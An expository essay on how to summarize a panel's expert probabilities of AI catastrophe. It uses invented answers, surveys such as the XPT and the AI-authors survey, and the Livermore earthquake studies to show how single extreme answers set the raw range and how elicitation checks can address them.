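# Keeping single extreme answers from setting the reported range of expert probabilities of AI catastrophe

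## What a range of expert probabilities means

An expert probability of AI catastrophe is a knowledgeable person's estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster. Researchers collect these estimates by survey because the event has never happened, so there is no past frequency to calculate from. A panel is a group of people who each give one probability for the same event. Their answers can range from practically zero to near certainty, and anyone reporting the panel's views to a minister or a company board has to summarize them.

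Expert probabilities can be reported as an average or as a raw range, the interval from the lowest answer to the highest. An average can be a figure that nobody holds, as when answers of 1% and 99% average to 50%. The raw range avoids this, but each end of it is one person's answer, and that person may have misread the question or may hold a view that almost no colleague finds defensible. Two fields are relevant to this problem. Robust statistics studies summaries that a few bad data points cannot greatly distort, and imprecise probability represents uncertain or divided opinion by a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

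Suppose that eleven experts give these probabilities of AI catastrophe:

0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 99%

The answers are invented, and all the calculations that follow use them. The raw range is 0.0001% to 99%. The median, the middle answer when sorted, is 5%. The mean is about 16%, which is higher than eight of the eleven answers, and it falls to 7.7% without the 99% answer. If an analyst reports only the mean, the audience can't tell that one person's answer accounts for more than half of it.

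### From eleven answers to one interval

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee, in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents the state of belief. In an expert panel, the members are actual people. Most authors also want the set to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it. The convex hull of a list of distributions is the smallest convex set that contains them all, which consists of the listed distributions and every weighted average of them.

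Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, proposed representing a group's opinion by the convex hull of its members' distributions (the set of all their weighted averages), because people who disagree can still share some ground. Everyone in the invented panel agrees that the probability is between 0.0001% and 99%, and the hull represents only that agreement. Choosing a single average would settle their disagreement without new evidence.

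The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set K gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{p \in K} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{p \in K} p(A).$$

Upper and lower probabilities determine each other, because the upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen. The panel's upper probability of catastrophe is 99%, so its lower probability of no catastrophe is 1%. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) applies the statistician Peter Walley's betting interpretation to groups. The lower probability is the highest price at which the group would buy a ticket that pays out if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which it would sell one. Suppose a ticket pays €1 million in the event of catastrophe, and assume the money could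 be collected. The whole panel would agree to buy it only at €1 or less, and to sell it only at €990,000 or more. At any price in between, at least one member would refuse to buy and at least one would refuse to sell.

For a yes-or-no event, a probability distribution is a single number p, since the other outcome has probability 1 − p. A convex set of such distributions is therefore an interval. *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) gives the general result that, with two outcomes, the convex hull of a credal set has at most two extreme points, and a single pair of bounds specifies it fully.

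The hull of the panel's answers is therefore the raw range. A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the numbers it averages, so the hull can't extend beyond the lowest and highest answers. It also has no gaps, because any number x between the lowest answer a and the highest answer b is a weighted average of the two, with weight (x − a)/(b − a) on b. In the invented panel, a weight of about 50.5% on the respondent at 99% and the rest on the respondent at 0.0001% gives an average of 50%.

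The range includes figures such as 50%, although nobody on the panel gave an answer between 30% and 99%, because it includes weighted averages of the members' answers. Elkin and Pettigrew also consider using the answers without the averages. The ends of the range are the same either way, because a set and its convex hull have the same lower and upper probabilities, as *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) records. One argument for including the averages comes from Pettigrew, who proved that, on standard measures of accuracy, a group figure is a weighted average of the members' answers if and only if there is no other figure that every member expects to be more accurate. A group figure of 99.5% fails this test because all eleven members would expect 99% to be more accurate. A figure of 50% passes because the respondent at 99% would expect any lower figure to be less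 accurate, and everyone else would expect any higher figure to be less accurate.

The reduction to an interval holds for one event at a time. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler imagine two meteorologists. One gives a 40% probability to rain tomorrow and 20% to heads on a biased coin, and the other gives 55% and 60%. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather, but averaging their opinions makes the two events dependent. The averaged probability of heads and rain together is 20.5%, while the averaged probabilities of heads and of rain multiply to 19%. Elkin and Wheeler count this against averaging, but the convex hull contains the same averages, so the example also counts against the hull and favours the bare set of answers. This problem would arise in a survey that asked about both AI catastrophe and, say, the arrival date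 of human-level AI, but not for a panel that answers one yes-or-no question. For such a panel, the case for a range is that an average conceals disagreement.

### Odds, and what evidence does to the range

Probabilities near 0% and 100% are easier to compare as odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19, 99% to odds of 99 to 1, and 0.0001% to odds of about 1 to a million. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a short form in odds:

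new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose a discovery is ten times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. The median respondent's probability then rises from 5% (odds of 1:19) to about 34% (odds of 10:19).

If all eleven accept the same ratio of ten, the raw range moves from 0.0001%–99% to about 0.001%–99.9%. Stewart and Ojea Quintana proved that revising every answer and then taking the hull gives the same set as taking the hull and revising everything in it. The mean lacks this property. The result depends on the panel agreeing about how strong the evidence is, which people often don't in disputes over AI.

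### Three things a reader may take the range to mean

Wagner, whom Stewart and Ojea Quintana cite, distinguished five things that a pooled opinion might be, including a rough summary, a compromise for making a decision, and the view an outsider should adopt after hearing the experts. Ranges are similarly ambiguous. "Experts put the probability between 0.0001% and 99%" could describe the spread of opinion, the probabilities that remain reasonable, or the error margin of an estimate.

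The raw range is accurate as a description of the spread of opinion, because someone did answer 99%. The only reason to remove that answer would be that it doesn't reflect the respondent's opinion, because they mistyped or misunderstood the question. One can still object that the range describes the eleven respondents poorly, since readers who see only its ends can't tell that ten of the eleven answers are 30% or lower.

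Which probabilities remain reasonable depends on the evidence, and a probability isn't reasonable just because an expert holds it. Elkin and Wheeler's Reasonable Range Principle runs from the lowest opinion in a group to the highest, but they state it for peers, people with the same evidence, expertise and powers of reasoning. Even among peers, they allow that when nine agree and one does not, the sensible outcome may be for the outlier to join the nine. Elkin and Pettigrew use the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. If the group's opinion is the hull, the full range from lowest to highest, it has to include this man's probability, and the method offers no way to give him less weight. Whether the respondent at 99% resembles him is a matter of judgement. Many people who think 99% is far too high would still say that it rests on arguments, unlike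 the denial that 2 + 2 = 4.

An error margin differs from the previous reading because it assumes one correct number that the range is supposed to surround. The philosopher Isaac Levi (1985) drew this distinction in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*. On what he called the black box construal, the set contains rival guesses at a single probability that exists but is hard to measure. On the permissibility construal, which he favoured, several probabilities are acceptable for use in decisions, and there is no further fact about which is right.

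The difference affects which choices are rational. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black fits both preferences, because the first requires it to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third. If the range for black, 0 to two thirds, is an error margin around one number, these people are making a mistake. Levi holds that every value in the range is permissible and that their choices are rational.

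The raw range is a poor error margin. Error margins shrink as data accumulate, but the raw range can only stay the same or widen as more people answer. It may also fail to contain the best estimate. *On the Behavior of the Robust Bayesian Combination Operator* (Karlsson, Johansson and Andler, 2009) distinguishes aggregating opinions from combining evidence. If two sources with independent evidence give the same hypothesis 70% and 80%, and neither favoured any hypothesis beforehand, Bayes' rule can give a combined probability of about 95%, above both. This does not contradict Elkin and Wheeler, whose peers share the same evidence and so have no independent evidence to combine. Respondents in surveys on AI catastrophe have probably read many of the same arguments, which makes them more like the peers than the independent sources, though how much more is uncertain.

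Readers do not reliably interpret a range as the writer intended. Johnson and Slovic told members of the American public that a chemical in drinking water gave a cancer risk of most likely 1 in a million, possibly as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half thought the highest figure was correct, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. In experiments by Dieckmann and colleagues, most people who saw only a range thought either that all its values were equally likely or that the middle ones were more likely, and a few thought the extremes were most likely. The pattern was much the same for ranges of an event's probability, as *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes, and giving a best estimate with a confidence level reduced the misreadings. A reader who assumes that the middle of the invented panel's range is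 most likely would settle near 50%, ten times the median.

Readers also seem to interpret disagreement among forecasters differently from imprecision. In the climate forecasting experiments of *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, readers perceived the range accurately when the forecasts were only imprecise. When the forecasts were imprecise and also contradicted each other, the median reader perceived a range about a third narrower than the real one. Readers may therefore mentally narrow a panel's range without knowing which answers to discount.

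Different remedies for extreme answers suit different interpretations of the range. Asking a respondent whether 99% was a slip helps under all of them. Trimming drops the same number of answers at each end, so the resulting range shows where most of the opinion lies, but not whether the dropped views were unreasonable. Epsilon-contamination starts from a central estimate such as the median and includes every probability that results from giving a small share of the weight to any other view. It suits someone who mostly trusts the central estimate and wants to know which other probabilities remain reasonable. Neither method produces an error margin, which would require evidence of how accurate such panels have been on questions whose answers are now known.

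## Why one respondent can set each end of the range

One person in the invented panel answered 99%. Without that answer, the raw range would have run from 0.0001% to 30%. Without the 0.0001% answer, it would have run from 0.1% to 99%. Any one of the other nine respondents could drop out, or switch to any other figure between 0.0001% and 99%, without changing the range.

Panels with very different opinions can therefore have the same raw range. If nine people on a panel answer 5%, one answers 0.0001% and one answers 99%, the panel is close to a consensus, but its raw range is 0.0001% to 99%. The range would be the same if five people answered 0.0001% and six answered 99%, even though that panel would be split into two camps.

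### The weights behind the ends

The convex hull consists of all weighted averages of the panel's answers. Its upper end puts all the weight on whoever gave the highest answer, and its lower end puts all the weight on whoever gave the lowest. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on machine-learning classifiers, states more generally that if a finite list of distributions generates a credal set, the lower and upper probabilities of any event occur at distributions on the list.

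An analyst who doesn't know which expert to trust has a respectable reason to allow every weighting. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Chau, Schrab and colleagues, 2025) describes a scientist in a similar position, who has insulin measurements from several German hospitals but doesn't know how well each hospital represents the country. With no basis for choosing weights, the scientist keeps all of them, and the result is the convex hull.

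But "every weighting" includes the one that gives a single respondent all the weight. Few analysts who say they don't know how to weight eleven experts would accept that. If the analyst caps each respondent's weight at a fifth, the highest possible average puts a fifth on each of the five highest answers and comes to about 33%. The lowest possible average comes to about 0.7%. So most of the width of the raw range depends on weightings that the analyst probably considers unreasonable.

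### How many answers it takes

Statisticians measure this fragility by the breakdown point, the smallest share of answers that must change to push a summary to its most extreme possible value. Changing one answer can push the upper end of a raw range to 100% or the lower end to 0%. The breakdown point of each end is therefore 1/n, or about 9% for eleven respondents. Changing two answers, one to 0% and the other to 100%, produces a range of 0 to 100%, which carries no information about the event.

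The lowest possible breakdown point is 1/n. The median's is much higher. *Robustness of deepest projection regression functional* (2018) gives it as ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. For eleven people that is 6/11, so a majority would have to change their answers to make the median break down.

Statisticians usually give the mean a breakdown point of 1/n as well, because one wild observation can move it any distance. That is true of incomes, which have no upper limit, but not of probabilities. The mean of eleven probabilities reaches 100% only if all eleven people answer 100%, and one person can move it by at most 100/11, or about nine percentage points. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that the definition of the breakdown point needs adapting when the quantity is bounded. Davies and Gather (2005) observe in *Breakdown and groups* that anyone who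 knows the possible values in advance can build an estimator that never breaks down.

*Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, a published comment on their paper, recommends remembering the spirit of the definition over its letter, which seems right here. Under the literal definition, the mean of a set of probabilities is almost impossible to break down, yet the single answer of 99% doubles the invented panel's mean. It raises the median only from 3.5% to 5% but more than triples the upper end of the raw range.

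A single extreme answer can shift an average of odds more than an average of percentages. The geometric mean of n odds (the nth root of their product) is zero if one respondent answers 0%.

### Larger panels have wider ranges

A new answer can widen the raw range but never narrow it. If ninety more experts joined the invented panel and all answered 5%, its range would still be 0.0001% to 99%.

Adding a respondent can widen the range but never narrow it. Suppose the analyst draws respondents at random from some population and no two answers are the same. After n people have answered, the next respondent has a 1/(n + 1) chance of setting a new high, because each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to hold the highest answer. The chance of a new low is the same, so the chance of widening the range is 2/(n + 1). This falls from one in six for the twelfth respondent to one in fifty for the hundredth.

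A second calculation shows how rare views get into the range. Suppose that a share s of the population holds some extreme view, say that catastrophe is at least 99% likely. A randomly chosen person does not hold it with probability 1 − s, and n independently chosen people all lack it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. So a panel of n includes at least one person who holds the view with probability

$$1 - (1 - s)^n.$$

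| Share of the population with the extreme view | Panel of 10 | Panel of 100 | Panel of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If one person in fifty holds a view, the chance that a random sample includes at least one such person passes one half at 35 respondents. If a share s of the population holds an extremely low view and an equal share holds an extremely high one, the chance that both appear among n respondents is 1 − 2(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − 2s)ⁿ. When s is 2%, that chance is only 3% in a panel of ten but 75% in a panel of a hundred. Real surveys don't draw at random, since people decide whether to answer, and friends of a respondent may be more likely to take part than strangers. These figures therefore show how the range tends to grow with the number of respondents, but they aren't forecasts for a particular survey.

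The range can grow only as far as the most extreme views anyone in the population holds. *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) reports a similar pattern in machine learning, with a group of trained models in place of experts and a task with three possible labels. With two or three models, even the widest credal sets could not cover every possible distribution over the labels. The sets could spread further as models were added, but beyond about 20 models, adding more made little difference.

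A ministry that interviews ten experts may hear answers from 1% to 20%. If it interviews ninety more, the range may widen to 0% to 95%, and a minister who takes the range as a measure of what experts know could easily conclude that the experts now know less. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, measures the precision of an interval as one minus its width. By that measure, the invented panel has a precision of about 70% without the respondent who answered 99%, and about 1% with that respondent.

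In *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, Nau (1999) objected to pooling experts by taking the union of their credal sets. The union can only grow as opinions are added, and it reflects only the least informative of them, whereas a larger group should at least be able to give a more precise result. Nau had in mind experts who give ranges of their own, so one vague expert can make the result less precise even when several others are precise. All eleven experts on the invented panel gave an exact figure, so the imprecision comes entirely from their disagreement.

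The opposite rule, keeping only the probabilities that every expert accepts, is no better, since none remain when eleven experts give different numbers. Nau instead proposes having each expert bet a limited stake and averaging their probabilities, weighted by stake. An expert with a tenth of the money then has a tenth of the influence, however extreme the opinion.

The widening is sometimes appropriate. Lyon describes someone who learns from a friend that an urn of 100 balls holds between 30 and 60 blue ones, and then hears from a more trustworthy friend that the first was lying. This person's interval should widen again, because the new information undermines the old. Similarly, dissent among later respondents may show that the first ten agreed only because they came from the same department. And if the range is supposed to describe the spread of opinion, a larger panel captures more of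 that spread. But the raw range widens by the same amount for a careful dissenter as for a typing error, and no amount of agreement narrows it again.

### What evidence does to the ends

One might hope that evidence will bring the ends together in time. Apply the odds form of Bayes' rule to a discovery that is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise, and suppose the whole panel accepts that ratio:

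| Answer before | Odds before | Odds after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 999,999 | 3 to 999,999 | 0.0003% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 297 to 1 | 99.7% |

The median has nearly tripled, and the raw range has widened slightly. Evidence three times as probable in a safe world as in one where AI causes catastrophe would lower the upper end only from 99% to 97%.

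Shared evidence can leave the range wide because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. The odds at the upper end of the invented range are about 99 million times the odds at the lower end, and that ratio stays the same after any evidence whose strength the panel agrees on. The range can still shrink in percentage points, but only when the evidence is strong enough to push all the answers towards one end of the scale. Evidence roughly ten thousand times as probable in a safe world as in one headed for catastrophe would bring the respondent at 99% down to 1%, and everyone else would be lower still. It is hard to think of a finding about AI, short of catastrophe itself, that respondents at both ends would agree was that strong.

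An answer of exactly 0 is worse, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. An answer of exactly 100% can't move either, since it amounts to an answer of 0 for the event not happening. If a panel contains one of each, its raw range will run from 0 to 100% whatever evidence arrives. Lyon, following the philosopher Susanna Rinard, discusses the same problem for a single thinker. Someone who begins with the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the hypothesis that every marble in an urn is green will still have the whole interval after drawing any number of green marbles. For a fixed strength of evidence, dividing the odds of any final probability between 0 and 1 by the likelihood ratio gives the odds of a starting probability that leads to it. Since the set contained every starting probability, it also contains every final one.

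Starting from a narrower interval would avoid the trap, but Rinard objects that any particular interval is arbitrary. Lyon answers that a person with no evidence shouldn't have a degree of belief to represent. That may work for the urn, but it doesn't help with a panel, where the answers of 0 and 100% come from people who presumably have evidence and have drawn opposite conclusions from it.

Lyon's discussion of sets in which some probabilities belong more fully than others applies better here. Lyon points out that the bulk of such a set can shift while its outer limits stay at 0 and 1, so learning still shows. In the table above it shows in the median, and a report that gives only the ends would not show it.

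### Raw ranges in three surveys

Surveys on AI catastrophe have the same features as the invented panel. Of the three below, one ended in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and another took place in the autumn of 2023, so these two are better evidence of how expert answers spread out than of what experts think at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent medians, from a survey in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

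For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, about 15% of the people they contacted. Participants received slightly different questions about extinction. The most general version, which 1,321 people answered, asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the answers and reported that they ranged from 0 to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0 and 70%.

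The raw range here is an uninformative 0 to 100%, and a survey this large was bound to produce something close to that. The middle 90% of answers runs from 0 to 70%, so about one respondent in twenty answered zero or very nearly zero, and about one in twenty answered 70% or more. A random sample of ten of the 1,321 respondents would include somebody at or near zero about 40% of the time, and a sample of a hundred would do so more than 99% of the time.

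One person is enough to set each end of the range, but in this survey dozens of people gave answers at or near the bottom, and deleting any one of them would not change the range. The raw range is the same whether 5% of a large panel gave the extreme answer or only one person did.

An earlier round of the survey, in 2022, asked 149 people the same question. Comparing the rounds shows how other summaries change with a larger panel.

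| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 149 | 1,321 |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Width of the middle half | 19 points | 19 points |
| Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Standard error of the mean | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |

The standard error (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents) indicates how far the mean might move if one repeated the survey with different people from the same population. It fell by about two thirds. The median and the middle half did not change, even though the later round drew on six venues and the earlier one on two. Once a survey has collected a 0 and a 100%, no later respondent can alter its raw range, so nobody could use that range to track changes of opinion from year to year.

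A large panel can have a narrow range, since the formula gives zero when nobody holds the extreme view. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 large language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk doesn't treat these as independent judgements, because the models probably reproduce what people have written, including published surveys of experts. Their agreement is therefore little evidence about the risk.

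The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 has the widest spread. As its organisers explain in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together specialists in various existential risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Participants worked in teams and were rewarded for persuading one another, but few changed their minds. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Among the superforecasters, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer.

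In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) counted seven zeros among 163 answers on AI extinction, six of them from superforecasters. Grilo supposed that the zeros stood for "astronomically low" and left them out of the averages, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. Grilo gives the rest as annual risks. Compounded over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, the lowest comes to about one in 100 billion and the highest to about 92%. The middle 90% of the non-zero answers run from about 0.0001% to 37%. About one in twenty of the real non-zero answers was lower than the invented panel's lowest answer, so that answer is not far-fetched.

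How much the lowest answer affects the range depends on the scale. In whole percentages, one in a million, one in 100 billion and exactly zero all look like 0%, so the highest answer sets nearly all of the visible width. On an odds scale, the lowest answer matters at least as much as the highest. To reach 50%, someone at one in a million would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a million, and someone at one in 100 billion would need a ratio of about 100 billion. No evidence could bring the seven people at zero to 50%.

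For the third survey, the organisers of the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security asked attendees before the event for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. Most attendees were leading figures in AI safety and related fields. The 59 answers that attendees agreed to share ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people answered 70% or higher.

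| Survey | Event | Answers | Raw range | Narrower range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 (historical) | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 163 | 0 to 92% | 0.0001% to 37% (middle 90%, zeros left out) | 1% (zeros left out) |
| AI authors, 2023 (historical) | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 1,321 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 70% (middle 90%) | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 59 | 5% to 95% | 14% to 50% (middle half) | 25% |

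The attendees' raw range is narrower than that of the AI authors, partly because there are far fewer attendees. The organisers had also invited people who already took the risk seriously, and none of the 59 answered at or near zero. If they had come from the same population as the AI authors, the probability that at least one would have done so is about 95%. The middle half of the attendees' answers spans 36 points, nearly twice the 19 points for the AI authors, although a comparison of the raw ranges would suggest that the AI authors disagree more.

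## Checking extreme answers before any calculation

Before calculating anything, an analyst should find out what the respondents with extreme answers meant. For the invented panel, that takes a short conversation with each of the respondents who answered 99% and 0.0001%. Either answer could be a slip, a rounded figure, a reply to a different question, or a considered dissent. Slips and misreadings are unsound because they don't express a considered probability for the event in question, but a considered dissent is sound, however strange it looks to the rest of the panel.

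| What the extreme answer is | How to test for it | What the analyst may do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or rounding | Read the figure back in another form, such as odds, and ask whether the respondent meant it | Correct it to the figure the respondent confirms |
| Reply to a different question | Ask the respondent to describe the event in their own words | Define the event and ask again |
| Considered dissent | Check that the respondent describes the event correctly, stands by the figure and can give reasons | Keep it |

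Suppose the respondent who answered 99% thought the form asked for the probability that humanity avoids catastrophe, and actually puts the risk at 1%. After correction, the panel's raw range is 0.0001% to 30%, and its mean falls from 16% to about 7%. If the respondent did mean 99%, the range and mean stay the same.

Checking only the extreme answers biases the range, because the corrections will often narrow it and hardly ever widen it. Someone who meant 0.05% but typed 5%, for example, would be exactly at the median, so nobody would check that answer. It is better to check every answer in the same way or, if that isn't practical, to check the extremes and a few others picked at random. The person asking shouldn't mention that an answer is extreme, since that encourages the respondent to conform.

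Analysts can't follow up with respondents to an anonymous survey, so the questionnaire itself has to include questions that test whether answers are consistent. The probability of catastrophe by 2050 can't exceed the probability by 2100, and extinction can't be more probable than "extinction or disempowerment". If a respondent's answers break such a rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the analyst can't tell what the right figure would have been. The honest options are to leave the inconsistent answers out and say so, or to report the result both with and without them.

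### Exact zeros and how to ask again

If a form accepts only whole percentages, an answer of 0 can mean any probability below 0.5%. Grilo had to guess what the XPT's zeros meant, but an analyst who can still reach the panel can ask the experts what they meant.

No evidence can change a probability of exactly 0 or 100%, so it helps to tell respondents who give one what it implies. Giving AI-caused extinction 0% implies that even if AI systems had already killed half of humanity, they would have no chance of killing the rest. Giving it 100% implies that no treaty, ban or technical breakthrough could prevent extinction. Most people who give these answers would probably withdraw them on hearing this. Anyone who doesn't holds a considered dissenting view, and their answer stays.

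Odds make it easier to ask an expert again about an extreme answer. The elicitor (the person collecting the estimates) can ask whether the event is more or less likely than 1 in 100, then 1 in 10,000, then 1 in a million. If the expert settles between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the midpoint in ratio terms is 1 in 100,000. For answers near 100%, the elicitor can ask the same questions about the chance of avoiding catastrophe. An answer of 99% leaves a 1 in 100 chance of avoiding it, and 99.99% leaves 1 in 10,000, a difference that people easily miss in percentages.

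The elicitor can use Bayes' rule to check an extreme answer by asking what finding would bring the respondent to 50%, or even odds, and how many times more probable that finding would be in a world headed for catastrophe than in a safe one. If the respondent says 1,000 times, their present odds must be 1 to 1,000, because multiplying them by 1,000 gives even odds. A respondent who wrote 0 but can name such a finding didn't mean 0. Few people estimate likelihood ratios well, so this check is better for exposing a false zero than for replacing it with a number.

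Asking for odds can also shift the answers. The XPT's organisers surveyed members of the public about the total risk of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and roughly 1 in 30 million, more than a million times lower, when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. People may answer too high in whole percentages because 1% looks like the smallest serious answer, and a list of rare events may lower their answers by suggesting that extinction belongs on the list. Specialists who work with small probabilities might be steadier than the public, but an analyst can't rely on that. It is safest to use one format for the whole panel, because re-asking only the experts who gave low answers, this time in odds, may create an extreme that the original format would not have produced.

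### When respondents answer different questions

Small changes of wording can matter even when nobody misreads the question. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, different respondents answered three versions of the question. The median was 5% for the general version, on extinction or disempowerment from AI, 10% for a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and 5% for a version about the next 100 years.

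Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the narrower question should not have received the higher figure. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to picture.

The general version of the question sets no deadline, which matters especially for high answers. Someone who thinks AI will eventually replace humanity, perhaps over thousands of years, could answer 99% and still agree with the median respondent about this century. That answer fits the question as written, but a reader who assumes the panel is talking about the coming decades will misunderstand it.

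The word "disempowerment" causes a similar problem. Respondents to the survey of attendees at the 2026 summit read it in incompatible ways. Suppose two people both expect a 10% chance of extinction, an 80% chance that people live comfortably while AI systems make all the important decisions, and a 10% chance that humans stay in charge. Asked for the chance of extinction or disempowerment, one will answer 90% if they count the comfortable outcome as disempowerment, and the other will answer 10% if they don't. The gap between their answers comes entirely from how they define the word. Asking separately about extinction and about a described form of disempowerment would remove it.

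Comparisons between surveys are even harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard where organisers adapted the general question from the 2023 survey and had the audience choose among ranges of probability. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, against 5% for the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. But the audience had chosen to come, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, the answer format was different, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. We can't tell how much of the roughly tenfold gap comes from each difference.

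### The Livermore earthquake estimates

Earthquake engineers faced the problem of extreme expert answers in the 1980s, when they had to estimate the danger to nuclear power plants in the eastern United States. Large earthquakes are rare there, so estimates depend heavily on judgement. Some experts estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur, and others how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance. Together, these estimates give the seismic hazard, which is the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level.

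Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published hazard estimates in 1989 for 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains, using 11 experts on earthquake frequency and five on ground motion. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), with funding from power companies, covered 56 of the same sites with six teams of geoscientists and its own weighting of three ground-motion models. A review panel of the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, later compared the two studies. Both ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's figures were consistently higher. The mean hazards differed by orders of magnitude, while the medians were much closer. The review panel noted that when numbers span several orders of magnitude, their average depends mostly on the largest, as the invented panel's mean does on its 99% answer.

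A single expert can cause this kind of distortion. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) wrote that in some studies an indefensibly high probability from one outlier, given equal weight, had swamped the other experts' answers. They did not name Livermore in that passage, and the laboratory's follow-up with its experts suggests a broader cause there, the way it had put its questions to all of them.

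Sobel, in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994), described the flaw. Seismologists commonly relate the number of earthquakes N to their magnitude m by a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_{10} N = a - b\,m$$

The 1980s questionnaires asked each expert for a and b, and for the uncertainty in each. But the two values are correlated, because a steeper line fits the same records only if it also starts higher. If an analyst varies them separately, the set includes lines that don't fit the records, and these spread far apart at large magnitudes. For example, an uncertainty of 0.1 in b becomes 0.7 in the logarithm at magnitude 7, which is a factor of five in the number of earthquakes, even before including any uncertainty in a.

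In 1992 the laboratory replaced the questionnaires with individual interviews. Interviewers showed each expert curves of recorded earthquakes alongside the curves implied by the expert's earlier answers. They then asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two magnitudes. Every expert's uncertainty shrank considerably, but their preferred values hardly moved. The ground-motion experts attended a workshop on recent research and then estimated the shaking in specific cases, such as a magnitude 5.0 earthquake 10 km away.

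The mean hazard at a shaking level of 0.2g (a fifth of the acceleration of gravity) fell by a factor of 5 to 30. New answers on earthquake frequency accounted for a factor of about 5, and new answers on ground motion for a factor of 1 to 10, apparently depending on the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had identified ground-motion modelling as the main source of uncertainty in the original study. Sobel also reported that merging the new ground-motion estimates into one model gave the same hazard as using each expert's model separately. In this case, asking better questions changed the result far more than how the answers were combined.

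The National Research Council panel considered the remaining gap between the Livermore and EPRI results small enough, given the uncertainties. But their agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because a few centuries of records can't confirm a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000.

A robust summary such as the median would not have been enough. *Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory (PPPL) Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Savy, 1989), which used the same experts to estimate the hazard for a fusion laboratory at Princeton, recommended the median for design purposes. The median resists a few extreme answers, but both it and the mean fell at the two sites where Sobel compared the old and new curves in detail. Using the median doesn't correct for a badly designed question that affects every expert's answer.

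### What the seismic committee recommended

The Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993, originally to reconcile the two studies. Its seven members, Budnitz and colleagues, concluded that the main pitfalls were in procedure more than in earth science. For the hardest questions, they recommended a panel led by a "technical facilitator/integrator", a person or small team who runs the discussion and takes responsibility for the combined result.

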